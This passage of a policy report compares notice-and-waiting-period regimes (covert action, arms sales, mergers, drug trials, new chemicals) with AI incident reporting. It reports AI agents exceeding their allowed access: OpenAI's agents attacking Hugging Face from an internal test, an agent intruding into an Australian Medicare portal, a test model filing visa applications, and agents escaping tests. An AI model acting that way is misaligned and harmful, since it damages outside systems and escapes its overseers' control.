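Lieu wants to pass the Kill Switch Act before then, but in late November it was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. His influence is growing because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November. He is also drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure, and has said he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further. His position is closer to Trahan's revised outline than to the bill she and Obernolte introduced.

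After the November elections, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count at least 259 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. In June, House Democrats were reluctant to give Republicans a victory before the vote, a concern that no longer applies. But most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 there and 290 in a full House. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) sees openings for bipartisan bills but considers their scope and timing uncertain under divided government. Each of the four bills has at least one Republican sponsor, so the search for the remaining votes would start with some Republican support.

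## When the US Congress is told but cannot easily refuse: covert action and arms sales

Under Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, ten congressional leaders would hear of the most urgent AI dangers. Congress has similarly required presidents to report covert actions and large arms sales since the 1970s. The president can usually go ahead with either despite objections from the members he has told.

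### Covert action: notice without a waiting period

A covert action is an attempt by the US government to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding its role. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the president must sign a written "finding" that the action supports foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The president must then report the finding to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the action begins.

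The law has two exceptions. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president may limit notice to eight people: the party leaders in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (Erwin, 2013) traces this rule to 1980 legislation. The president may also give no advance notice, provided he explains the delay and informs the committees "in a timely fashion", though that section of the law does not define "timely".

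In other respects the duty is demanding. The committees can ask for any document about a covert action, including its legal basis, and agencies must tell them about significant failures and changes of plan. But under another section of the U.S. Code, an intelligence activity can start without the committees' approval. The law also sets no waiting period, so the president can report a finding and begin the operation the same day.

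President Reagan showed how much the exceptions could matter. On 17 January 1986 he signed a finding that authorised the secret transfer of missiles to Iran, and he did not tell the committees. Several months later, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006), the CIA's director signed an agreement with the leaders of the Senate committee, promising them advance notice whenever an existing operation was about to supply significant military equipment for the first time. The senators learned about the missiles that November, after the press reported them.

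### Senator Rockefeller's letter

On 17 July 2003, White House officials briefed Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, on a programme under which the National Security Agency intercepted Americans' international communications without warrants. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney the same day. He wrote the letter by hand because not even a typist could know about the programme, according to *Read Rockefeller's Letter*, a commentary published by the Norman Lear Center.

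Rockefeller pointed out that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff or counsel. He therefore felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities", as quoted by Media Matters (2006). Talking Points Memo reported that he could not discuss the briefing even with other senators on his committee. He kept a copy of the letter and released it in December 2005, after the press revealed the programme. The journalist James Risen, quoted by the digital rights group EFF, found no evidence that Cheney replied.

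The programme was not itself a covert action, because the legal definition excludes activities whose main purpose is to gather intelligence. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Dennis Blair, a later director of national intelligence, told the Senate committee that the eight-leader limit should not have applied. *“Gang of Four” Congressional Intelligence Notifications* (Rollins and Lange, 2012) describes the typical practice for sensitive programmes of this kind, in which agencies orally brief only four people, the chairs and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees, although no statute provides for this.

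Rockefeller's critics thought he had exaggerated his weakness. Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, said a senator had "significant tools" for influencing the executive branch and that "feigning helplessness" was not one of them, The Washington Times (2005) reported. The ban on consulting colleagues may also have been weaker than it seemed. It appears to rest more on convention than on a binding rule, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress*.

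Roberts had a point, since a senator can delay bills and nominations. But Rockefeller would have had to do so without telling other senators why. He was worried about the programme but did not know enough to make a case against it, and he needed expert advice to know whether it was lawful.

The briefings also helped the administration. Once the programme was public, Bush and Cheney cited them as proof of congressional oversight. The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A ‘CYA’* reports a later interview in which Cheney said everyone in the room had "signed up to it" and nobody had objected. Rockefeller had already rejected such claims in a press release, reposted by Progress Pond, saying the administration had never given members an opportunity to approve or disapprove. When people are notified but can do nothing about it, the notifier may later treat their silence as consent.

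In 2010 Congress loosened the secrecy a little. It kept the eight-leader rule but tightened the president's duties under it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*. If the president limits a notice to the eight leaders, he must now explain why in writing and give the other committee members a general description. Within 180 days he must either show them the finding or justify the restriction again. These rules apply only to covert actions, so they would not have helped Rockefeller, and they don't guarantee a briefed member access to a lawyer or an engineer.

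### Money, hearings and later law

The budget is the strongest legal tool for members of Congress who object to a covert action. Intelligence agencies may not spend money on an activity for which Congress has denied funds. In early 1976 Congress used a defence spending bill to end covert aid to factions in Angola's civil war. In 1984 it barred intelligence agencies from supporting the Contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. Members of Reagan's National Security Council staff kept the rebels supplied anyway, partly with profits from the missile sales to Iran.

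In both cases the press had already exposed the operation, so members could argue openly for a ban and win majorities in both chambers. Eight leaders briefed in secret cannot easily do that, because they would have to ask hundreds of colleagues to vote against something they could not describe. Private objections may sometimes have persuaded a president to change or drop a plan, but a president who gave way would have little reason to announce it, so the public record probably understates their influence.

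Publicity also made hearings and subpoenas possible in the surveillance case. In June 2007, almost four years after Rockefeller wrote his letter, the Senate Judiciary Committee (2007) subpoenaed White House records on the programme. Most of the senators demanding the records had learned of the programme from journalists rather than from official notices.

### Arms sales: how Congress lost its veto

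Arms sales are much less secret, and Congress gets time to respond. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026) sets out the notice periods in the Arms Export Control Act:

| Buyer | Notice before the sale | Major defence equipment worth at least | Other defence goods and services worth at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO and its members, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel, New Zealand | 15 days | $25 million | $100 million |
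| All others | 30 days | $14 million | $50 million |

These waiting periods keep running while Congress is in recess. When one ends, the administration may conclude the sale unless Congress has passed a law blocking it.

Under the law of the 1970s, Congress could block an arms sale more easily, because both chambers could do it by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. The Supreme Court ended this power in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a case about immigration. The attorney general had agreed to let Jagdish Chadha remain in the United States after he overstayed a student visa, and the House of Representatives cancelled that decision by a vote of its own, as immigration law then allowed. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by legislating, which means both chambers must pass a measure and present it to the president for signature or veto.

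A concurrent resolution against an arms sale fails the second requirement, so in 1986 Congress replaced it with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. A president who has proposed a sale will almost always veto a resolution against it.

The new rule determined the outcome of an arms sale within months. In April 1986 Reagan proposed selling missiles to Saudi Arabia, and the Senate voted 73 to 22 to block the sale. The House voted 356 to 62 for its own version, then passed the Senate's. Before *Chadha*, majorities like these would have blocked the sale. Reagan vetoed the resolution, and the Senate's attempt to override him got 66 of the 67 votes needed.

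No joint resolution of disapproval has ever stopped an arms sale, according to the Congressional Research Service. Its fact sheet *Joint Resolutions of Disapproval Under the Arms Export Control Act* counts 102 joint and 172 concurrent resolutions introduced since 1974. In 2019 both chambers passed three joint resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. President Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. In April 2026 the Senate rejected motions to take up resolutions against sales to Israel of bulldozers (40 votes to 59) and bombs (36 to 63), according to Libnanews' *Weapons in Israel*.

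Still, opposition in Congress has changed some sales. In 1981 Reagan made written commitments to win a Senate vote on radar aircraft for Saudi Arabia, and Congress later required him to certify, before delivery, that he had met them. In 1986 he dropped shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the Saudi package on the day he vetoed the resolution against the sale. In 2016 members objected to using American aid to finance F-16 fighters for Pakistan. The State Department told Pakistan to pay with its own money, and the offer expired when Pakistan didn't accept in time. In each case the administration wanted something, such as votes or money, that Congress could make harder to get.

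Giroti (2026), in *Made in the U.S.A*, proposes requiring Congress to pass a joint resolution of approval before a sale could proceed. This would be compatible with *Chadha* because the president would sign the resolution. Congress would no longer need a two-thirds majority to block a sale, since a veto could not force through a sale that Congress had not approved. But Congress would have to find time to vote even on sales that hardly anyone opposed, and allies would wait for weapons if it did not.

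### The informal hold

For decades, committee leaders had a more effective, non-statutory power to delay arms sales. In February 1976 the Defense Department promised to tell Congress about major sales before sending the formal notice. Since 2012 the State Department has given the two foreign affairs committees this preview 20 to 40 days before the formal notice. The chair or senior minority member of either committee can then place a "hold" on a sale while asking questions or seeking changes. By custom, the department does not send the formal notice until the member lifts the hold.

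A hold therefore works like a veto, although the department is legally free to ignore it. It also lets both sides bargain in private, without embarrassing the foreign buyer. The Stimson Center's *Eroding What’s Left of Congressional Arms Transfer Oversight* calls holds one of the few practical tools Congress has for overseeing arms sales.

There is a reasonable case against giving one legislator so much power. A senior member of the minority party can delay a sale that the president and most of Congress support, and the custom sets no time limit. A president who thinks an ally needs weapons urgently can invoke the Act's emergency clause, which waives the waiting period if he gives Congress a detailed justification. President Trump's secretary of state used it in 2019 for 22 transfers to Middle Eastern countries, and President Biden's used it twice in December 2023 for sales to Israel.

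Trump's second administration has gone further by ignoring holds without declaring an emergency. In February 2025 it sent Congress formal notice of $8 billion in arms for Israel while the informal review was still under way (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *Trump administration moves to send $8 billion in arms to Israel*, 2025). In May it overrode a hold on sales to the United Arab Emirates by Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He had objected to the Emirates' support for a Sudanese militia that the US government had accused of genocide. Meeks then turned to formal resolutions (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks Blasts Trump Administration for Bypassing Congress on UAE Arms Sale*).

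The pattern continued in 2026. Reader Supported News' *Trump Officials Bypass Congress to Push Billions in Weapons Aid to Israel* quotes Meeks as saying that the State Department gave him one hour's warning in January before it notified Congress of more than $6 billion in sales to Israel. In March the administration declared an emergency to push through 11 packages for Gulf states and Jordan, some of which the committees had never seen. Mediaite's *Trump Admin Uses Wartime Powers to Sidestep Congress* noted that the Act permits this. The administration declared another emergency in May. Meeks put the May sales at over $25 billion, but Truthout's *Trump Bypasses Congress on $8.6B Arms Deal* gives a much lower total.

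Those emergencies came during a war with Iran, and some of the buyers were short of air defences. That does not explain a June sale of more than $700 million in equipment to Turkey. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks Issues Statement on State Department Bypassing Congress on Arms Sale*, the department invoked no emergency, gave no written reason, and was selling items that would take years to deliver. Meeks is a political opponent of the administration, but his main claim, that the department went ahead without his clearance, fits the earlier cases.

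In September, Meeks refused to clear the sale of 40,000 heavy bombs to Israel. The Associated Press wrote in *Top Democrat places hold on Trump administration’s plan to sell heavy bombs* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) that his objection would probably not affect the sale. Scott (2026) reported in *Senate Democrat Jeanne Shaheen Joins Gregory Meeks* that Senator Jeanne Shaheen, Meeks's counterpart on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, also placed a hold on it.

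The law did not change during these two years, and committee leaders still received notices. Their power depended on the State Department's willingness to wait, and they had no legal remedy when it stopped waiting. Meeks may gain some influence in January. The Times of Israel's *Key US House Democrat refuses to clear $2.8 billion bomb sale* reported in September that he would become the committee's chairman if Democrats won the House, which they did in November. The Act gives House members no way to force a resolution out of that committee, so its chair largely decides whether the House votes on a sale. But a resolution that passed would face Trump's veto.

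### Where the comparison with AI fails

Congress could halt an AI model by passing an ordinary law. The developer could not veto it, and the president might well sign it, since he would not be defending a decision of his own. *Chadha* also leaves Congress free to give a federal agency the power to stop a release, as the FRONTIER Act would. The decision prevents Congress from keeping that power for itself or its committees, so if a law sent AI reports only to congressional leaders, no recipient could lawfully issue a stop order.

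Control of the budget gives Congress less leverage over a company, because most of a developer's money comes from investors and customers. Congress could threaten its government contracts, but a developer with few of them would lose little.

Congress can pass a law to block an arms sale until the weapons are delivered, which may take years. An AI developer can release a model to millions of people in a day, and nobody can reliably recall published weights. A 30-day waiting period might therefore be more useful before a model release than before an arms sale, while a law passed six months later would be less useful.

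Presidents also know when they have authorised a covert action or an arms sale, so they can notify Congress beforehand, whereas OpenAI learned of its agent's intrusion in Australia only weeks after it happened.

Current practice in AI is closer to the informal hold. OpenAI also accepted a restriction that no published order required when it limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. But a company that did not need the government's goodwill, or judged that officials would not retaliate, could ignore such a request, just as the State Department went ahead despite Meeks's hold.

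## Notice with a waiting period: mergers, drug trials and new chemicals

Congress gets 15 or 30 days to object to an arms sale, but it has no power it can realistically use in that time. Companies must notify federal regulators before completing a large merger, testing a new drug on people or manufacturing a new chemical. Those regulators also have a set period to respond, but they have powers they can realistically use within it. The rules differ in what happens if the regulator does nothing. In 2016 Congress reversed that default for chemicals but kept the notice requirement, so the results before and after can be compared.

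| Planned act | Wait after notice | If the regulator does nothing | What it takes to stop the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large merger | 30 days, longer if officials ask for more information | The merger may go ahead | A court order |
| First human trial of a drug | 30 days | The trial may begin | A hold by the regulator |
| Sale of a drug | Until approval | Sale remains unlawful | Nothing |
| New chemical, before June 2016 | 90 days | Manufacture may begin | A finding of risk, followed by action |
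| New chemical, since June 2016 | Until the regulator makes a finding | Manufacture remains unlawful | Nothing |

### Mergers: a wait that officials can extend

Before 1976, companies often completed a merger before officials had time to study it. The government could sue afterwards, but the cases were long, and courts were often unwilling to break up the merged company even if the merger had been unlawful. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act was meant to let officials act first. The Federal Trade Commission's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* describes how it works:

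1. The buyer and the seller each send details of the deal and their businesses to the FTC and the Justice Department.
2. They wait 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer or a bankruptcy sale. Officials can end the wait early.
3. If officials need to know more, they issue a "second request" for documents and data before the wait ends.
4. Once both companies have substantially complied, officials usually have another 30 days. The companies may then complete the deal unless the government has taken action to stop it.

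The second 30 days begin only after the companies have answered, so the companies gain nothing by answering slowly. The deadline in OpenAI's framework for AI evaluations lacks this feature.

Companies reported 2,006 deals in the year to September 2025. Among the deals for which the law allows a second request, officials opened an initial investigation into about 9.7% and issued second requests for 41, or 2.1%. The great majority of companies therefore only had to file some paperwork and wait a month or less.

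Officials took enforcement action against 18 deals, including two that companies had not reported under the Act. Officials challenged five of the deals in court. Companies abandoned another four under scrutiny and settled or restructured the remaining nine.

Neither agency can block a merger without a court order. In August 2025 the FTC challenged Edwards Lifesciences' purchase of JenaValve, which would have combined the only two companies running clinical trials of devices to treat a potentially fatal heart condition. A judge issued a preliminary injunction and the companies abandoned the deal. The FTC lost its case against the private equity firm GTCR's purchase of Surmodics, a maker of coatings for medical devices, but says the lawsuit still prompted the companies to sell part of the overlapping business. Having to persuade a judge protects companies from weak objections, but it also requires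 officials to assemble evidence before the waiting period ends. Anthropic's proposal for court-ordered suspensions in California would put state officials in a similar position.

The length of the wait does not depend on how busy officials are. Reported deals more than doubled between fiscal years 2020 and 2021, from 1,637 to 3,520, while the share that drew a second request fell from 3.0% to 1.9%. The additional deals may have been less worrying, or officials may have been too busy to investigate more of them. The published figures don't show which explanation is right.

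### Drugs: one agency, two defaults

A company or researcher who wants to test a new drug on people must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold" or gives permission sooner. Once the application is in effect, the drug can be shipped without the approval it would otherwise need, according to *Investigational New Drug Application* in the eCFR, the online edition of the current rules.

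The FDA's drug centre received 1,960 of these applications in 2025, according to the agency's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts*. In fiscal year 2013, the centre put 125 of 1,410 first applications on hold, or 8.9%.

A hold takes effect without a court order. When the FDA was writing its rules, one commenter wanted holds to wait until the company had exhausted its appeals, unless patients' safety or rights were at stake. The FDA replied that its procedures had to suit a system that gives reviewers little time, and that researchers can significantly change a trial once it has begun. The FDA can therefore halt a trial even after the 30 days have passed and the trial is under way.

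To sell the drug, by contrast, a company needs the FDA's approval, and if reviewers are late, the drug stays off the market. According to preliminary figures, the FDA approved 76% of the priority marketing applications filed in fiscal year 2024 and 68% of the others in the first round of review. The American Action Forum, a think tank, counts an average of just under 56 novel drug approvals a year over the past decade, and a ten-year total of 157 letters declining to approve a novel drug as submitted. A company that receives such a letter can fix the problem and apply again.

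The two defaults reflect how many people a mistake could hurt. In a first trial, doctors usually give the drug to a few dozen volunteers who have agreed to the risk, and watch them closely, while a drug on sale may reach millions. If reviewers miss a problem in a trial application, the harm is likely to be limited, and the FDA can still intervene. Requiring explicit approval for every small trial would delay a lot of research to prevent a few mistakes.

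A similar division might suit AI models, with a short wait before a preview for a few selected customers and explicit approval before general release. But the risks of a drug trial fall mainly on its volunteers, whereas an AI model can harm outsiders before any customer uses it, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from an internal test. To justify the lighter rule for previews, a developer would have to limit what the model can reach as well as who can use it.

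### Chemicals: the same notice with the default reversed

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it makes or imports a new chemical commercially. *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains how the duty changed. Under the original law, the company could start production after 90 days unless the EPA found an unreasonable risk and took action. Since 22 June 2016, the company has had to wait until the EPA makes a formal finding about the risk and takes any steps the finding requires.

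Before the change, the EPA made formal findings on about 20% of notices and "dropped" the other 80% from further review, according to its *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. Staff had usually taken at least a first look at the dropped chemicals but did not have to conclude that they were safe. The EPA must now make a finding on every notice, which it describes as a roughly fivefold increase in its workload.

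Some of the EPA's findings before 2016 did not lead to restrictions on a chemical. The agency's earlier *Summary of Accomplishments* reports that about 10% of notices led to restrictions, further testing or withdrawal under threat of regulation. The EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* lists 40,151 standard notices since 1979, 1,729 consent orders (agreements that limit how a company may make or use a chemical) and 2,082 withdrawals in the face of action. Together, the orders and withdrawals come to a similar share, 9.5% of the notices.

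Restrictions have since become much more common. Between June 2016 and April 2025, the EPA completed 2,267 cases, with these results:

| Result | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed without restrictions | 777 | 34% |
| Allowed with restrictions | 1,001 | 44% |
| Blocked, at least until further testing | 23 | 1% |
| Withdrawn by the company | 466 | 21% |

In fiscal year 2015, the last full year under the old default, the EPA received 589 standard notices and issued 48 consent orders. That is about 8%, compared with 44% of completed cases since the change.

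Even though the EPA's silence now counts as refusal, the agency has rarely kept a chemical off the market altogether. Ten of its 23 decisions to block a chemical came in fiscal year 2024, and a federal appeals court struck down nine of those ten. The change mainly strengthened the EPA's position in negotiations over conditions, because a company can't start production without the agency's decision.

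The default does not explain the whole increase. The 2016 law also requires the EPA to issue an order when it finds "insufficient information" about a chemical, so some chemicals face restrictions because of missing data rather than a known danger. Officials' policies matter too. In fiscal year 2019 the EPA allowed 267 chemicals without restrictions and 79 with them. In 2023, under the same default, it allowed 20 without restrictions and 86 with them.

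### The backlog

According to EPA (2016), the agency was reviewing about 115 valid notices when the law changed, and staff reassessed them all under the new rules before their 90-day review periods ended. But by January 2017 the queue had grown to about 600 submissions, according to the law-firm note *EPA Confirms It Will Regulate Most New Chemicals*. The EPA then cut it to about 150.

The backlog later grew again. The American Chemistry Council, which represents manufacturers, counted 204 standard notices under review in January 2021 and 361 in June 2023. By April 2025, the EPA had 427 pending cases, including notices about microbes and significant new uses of chemicals. In July 2026, the council counted 453 new chemicals under review, of which 416 had passed the 90-day deadline and 307 had been waiting for more than a year.

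Companies cause some of this delay. In April 2025, the EPA was waiting for the company to supply information or sign an order in 136 of the 427 cases. The GAO reported that when companies send information late, EPA staff often have to redo their risk assessments, which can add months.

The GAO found that the EPA typically finished less than 10% of its standard reviews within 90 days between 2017 and 2022. Officials did not consider the rest late, because EPA rules let a company "voluntarily" suspend the 90-day period, and the agency had obtained a suspension in almost all cases. A company has little reason to refuse, because it still cannot start production when the 90 days are over. If it insists on a quick answer, the EPA may decide that the agency lacks information and issue a restrictive order.

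Officials blamed a lack of staff and money. The EPA's budget for chemicals stayed roughly level for six years after Congress expanded the agency's duties. In fiscal year 2022 the responsible office had the equivalent of 305 full-time employees and estimated that it needed 374. In June 2022 the division that reviews new chemicals had only two specialists in assessing risks to human health.

GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) reports interviews with 19 manufacturers, 16 of which complained of delays. Eleven said the review process had harmed relations with customers, and six said it gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones. The auditors warn that these answers do not represent the whole industry. Still, a delay reduces safety if the new chemical would have replaced a more dangerous one.

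Companies also file far fewer standard notices than they used to, down from 589 in fiscal year 2015 to 167 in 2024. Slow reviews may have discouraged some companies, and the timing suggests that fees did too. The steepest fall, from 371 to 178, came in fiscal year 2019, which began in the same month that the EPA finalised a new fee schedule.

Under the old default, when the EPA had too few reviewers, chemicals reached the market with less scrutiny, and the people exposed to them bore the risk, mostly without knowing it. Now the same shortage delays manufacturers, who know why they are waiting and can lobby Congress about it. They have an interest in a better-staffed EPA, but also in weakening the requirement that it make a finding.

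### The attempt to change the default back

Congress is now considering the second option. In January 2026, House Republicans released a draft bill that would make it harder for the EPA to take more time to review a new chemical (Borst, *House GOP unveils sweeping chemical law reforms*, 2026). A Senate committee published a narrower draft on 26 February (Bloomberg Law, *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program*, 2026).

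At a hearing on the Senate draft, Senator Alex Padilla objected that it could let chemicals through because an understaffed EPA had missed a deadline. Michal Freedhoff, who ran the EPA's chemical safety office under President Biden, said this would resemble a return to the 1976 law. JD Supra's legal analysis *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* disagrees. Apart from one "stewardship pathway", it finds nothing in the draft that would let a company bring a chemical to market because the EPA had not finished its review.

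The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on Reforms to TSCA* suggests more directly that Congress consider "deemed approvals" where the EPA fails to act, so that the agency's silence would again count as consent. It also offers a milder alternative, a final date by which the EPA must decide on the evidence it has. This would end indefinite delays without approving chemicals by default, though rushed officials might refuse or restrict a chemical just to be safe.

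### What a waiting period needs

A waiting period protects people only if the notice arrives before the act, while the act is still easy to stop. The merger law meets this condition because the companies cannot complete the deal until the wait is over. Europe's model reports do not meet it because a developer may file one on the day of release. Suppose the developer that found its model could shut down a power grid had to report the finding and then wait 30 days before release. If it reported on 1 March, it could not release the model until 31 March, nine days later than planned.

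The recipient must also be able to review the notice in time. The merger agencies manage this by examining only a small share of deals closely. An AI regulator would receive far fewer notices than the EPA, but each could require weeks of testing, and CAISI's staff is small. If the regulator fell behind, either dangerous models would go on sale unexamined or safe ones would be delayed, depending on whether developers could release a model when the waiting period ended without a decision.

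Finally, someone needs the power to act before the waiting period ends. That power can be weaker than a complete veto. The FTC, for example, has to convince a judge to block a merger, but the threat of a lawsuit is often enough to make companies change or abandon a deal.

All these systems rely on an identifiable moment, such as a merger's completion, a trial's first dose or the start of commercial production. Releasing an AI model is such a moment, but training and internal use may not have one. A model acquires skills over months of training, and its developer may discover them only later. Internal use can begin with a few engineers and spread through the company without anyone deciding to launch it.

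Legislators could tie the waiting period to a specific moment, such as the start of a very large training run, but officials would then have little to examine, as with the EU's notice about computing power. Amodei suggests a later delay, before a new model helps develop the next one, when officials would have a finished model to test. But engineers might already be using the model for other work by then, and agents can escape from a test before the delay begins. For activities that change while under way, the FDA's power to halt an ongoing trial is a better precedent than its 30-day wait.

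## When notice alone protects and when it does not

Regulators of mergers, drug trials and new chemicals have powers they can use while a company waits. Most recipients of AI notices so far have had weaker powers over the developer, or none. The table compares the two groups and includes the older cases from Congress.

| Case | Trigger | Recipient | Power over the notifier | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
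| Hugging Face breach, California | Attack by OpenAI's agents | Office of Emergency Services | None | An official said the law required no report |
| Hugging Face breach, EU | The same attack | European Commission | Can restrict a model, since August 2026 | OpenAI gave notice; no restriction by early December |
| Fable 5 | A jailbreak that Amazon found | White House, Treasury and Commerce | Export licence requirement | Anthropic withdrew two models the next day |
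| GPT-5.6 | Hacking skill before release | White House and Commerce | Informal request | OpenAI limited the release for 13 days |
| Medicare portal | Intrusion by OpenAI's agent | Services Australia | None | Notice came after 84 days; the agency closed its portal |
| Visa applications | 20 filings by Anthropic's test model | State Department | None of its own | The White House demanded immediate notice in future |
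| Surveillance programme, 2003 | A briefing on warrantless interception | Senator Rockefeller and a few others | Little they could use in secret | He objected; the programme continued |
| Arms sales | A proposed sale above a set value | Congress | Waiting period, then a law the president can veto | No resolution has ever stopped a sale |
| Mergers | A planned large merger | FTC and Justice Department | Waiting period, then a lawsuit | 18 enforcement actions in a year with 2,006 reported deals |
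| Drug trials | A planned first human trial | FDA | A hold, before or during the trial | Holds on 8.9% of first applications in fiscal 2013 |
| New chemicals | Planned manufacture | EPA | Silence permitted until 2016 and has forbidden since | The share restricted rose from about 8% to 44% |

Even a recipient with strong powers may change little for months after receiving a notice. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research group GovAI, reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach. But EU rules do not require an independent investigation of such an incident or make developers routinely share the lessons with one another. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, considers the breach reportable under the AI Act but doubts that every future breach will be. The Act's definition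 covers serious harm to property, which Herbosch says appears to mean physical objects, and the Commission has had to work around this problem in its guidelines.

### The argument against bare notice

Critics of bare notice, meaning a duty to notify someone who has no power to stop the notifier, can make their case in four steps:

1. Somebody has to act to avert a harm.
2. The developer that gives the notice has reasons not to act.
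3. The recipient cannot act.
4. Therefore the notice averts nothing.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because people other than the developer and the recipient may act. Critics also treat the developer's behaviour as fixed, but a company that knows it must report break-ins may work harder to prevent them. The argument needs two more premises to be valid, each of which is sometimes true: that nobody else learns of the danger in time, and that the duty to report does not change what the developer does.

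Somebody clearly has to act, but stopping the model is only one option. Hugging Face contained the attack before it knew whose agents were responsible. If a model can shut down a power grid, electricity companies can repair the flaws it exploits. People at risk from other dangers can do much less to protect themselves. If a model could help someone make a new pathogen, a warning might help health agencies prepare, but nobody could protect a whole population in the few weeks before a release.

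A developer may hold back even when it has reasons to go ahead. A delay costs revenue and may let a rival overtake it, and the developer may sincerely think that officials are exaggerating, as Anthropic did when it kept Fable 5 on sale. But OpenAI paused some work on GPT-6 Astra and limited access to the model's hacking abilities without any published order. When the company restarted its hacking tests in July, its leaders had not yet grasped what their own staff had found, so they may have needed better information more than an official to overrule them.

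The recipient's ability to act varies most from case to case. Rockefeller could do almost nothing, and the same is true of California's Office of Emergency Services. Services Australia could at least close its own portal, and the FTC can often change a merger by threatening to sue.

Notice alone therefore fails when the developer is determined to go ahead, the recipient has no power over the developer, and the people at risk either don't hear in time or can't protect themselves. In the earlier example of the model that could attack the power grid, a report to the Commerce Department would protect people only if electricity companies heard about it and could finish repairs before the release.

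### Four ways a notice can protect people

Notice protects people most directly when the recipient acts on it. The recipient needs some power to do so, though not necessarily over the notifier. This works just as well when the notice is confidential. The merger agencies, for example, read companies' filings in private and still stop deals.

A developer may also behave better if it knows it will have to disclose what happened. How much better depends on whose reaction it fears. A public notice reaches customers, investors, journalists and courts, while a confidential one reaches only an official. If that official can do nothing and tells nobody, the developer has little to fear from an honest report. California's incident reports are confidential, so the main pressure on a developer there comes from the penalty for not reporting. That penalty encourages reports but does little to encourage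 safer tests.

Third parties may be able to defend themselves if they are told of the danger. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) cites the Hugging Face breach as evidence that the United States needs better requirements to share information. A notice can also help organisations whose systems the agent never accessed. After the Medicare breach, Australia's home affairs department ordered every part of the government to check its systems by March 2027 for weaknesses that AI agents could exploit, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. OpenAI's email came too late to protect the portal, but it may have left time to fix some of these other systems before an agent exploits them.

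Finally, a record of incidents may help legislators write later laws. Hoefer argues that governments will find it easier to deal with harm from AI if everyone works from the same facts. Australia's plan for a new regulator came directly from its review of the Medicare breach. This protection comes too late for the first victims, and it depends on legislators learning what happened. So far they have learned little from mandatory reports. GovAI notes that the public heard of recent incidents through independent research and disclosures by developers, hacked companies and government evaluators.

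### What researchers have measured

AI reporting laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effects. The nearest evidence comes from laws on stolen data, mine safety and heart surgery, nearly all of which concern notice to the public.

In 2003, American states began requiring companies to tell people when their personal data had been stolen. By 2018 every state had such a law. Because the states adopted these laws in different years, economists can compare states that had one with states that did not yet. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) made this comparison in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

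In an earlier draft, Romanosky and colleagues explain that their method accounts for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes in a given year. They also describe two ways the laws might work. People who receive a notice can freeze their credit or close accounts, and companies can improve their security to avoid having to send one. The 6.1% figure combines both effects, and the study cannot separate them.

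Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, compared individual clauses of the laws. For each state that adopted a clause, Kesari built a comparison from a weighted mix of states that had not. The estimated changes in reports of identity theft were:

| Clause | Change in reports |
|---|---|
| Companies must tell the people affected | −5.55% |
| They must also tell a state regulator | −9.58% |
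| They must give notice within a fixed time | −9.32% |
| They must disclose even breaches they judge low-risk | +4.91% |

The estimate for regulators is the best evidence here that an expert recipient matters, since a regulator can investigate a breach and recover money for consumers. But companies in those states also had to tell the public, so the study does not show what a confidential report alone would achieve. The estimate for fixed deadlines is less reliable than the others because the comparison states matched the real ones much less closely.

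The increase in the last row is surprising. Romanosky and colleagues mention that people who receive too many notices may stop paying attention to them, which is one possible reason. Extra notices might also lead people to report thefts they would otherwise have ignored, though Kesari found no strong evidence of that. If the first explanation is right, a duty to report every minor oddity in an AI agent's behaviour could leave people less safe than a narrower duty would.

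*Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) found that neither the number of breaches nor the number of stolen records fell after states passed their laws. The study looked directly at whether companies behaved better, using a nonprofit's records of data breaches from 2005 to 2019. Identity theft fell in the years to 2010, but not over the whole period.

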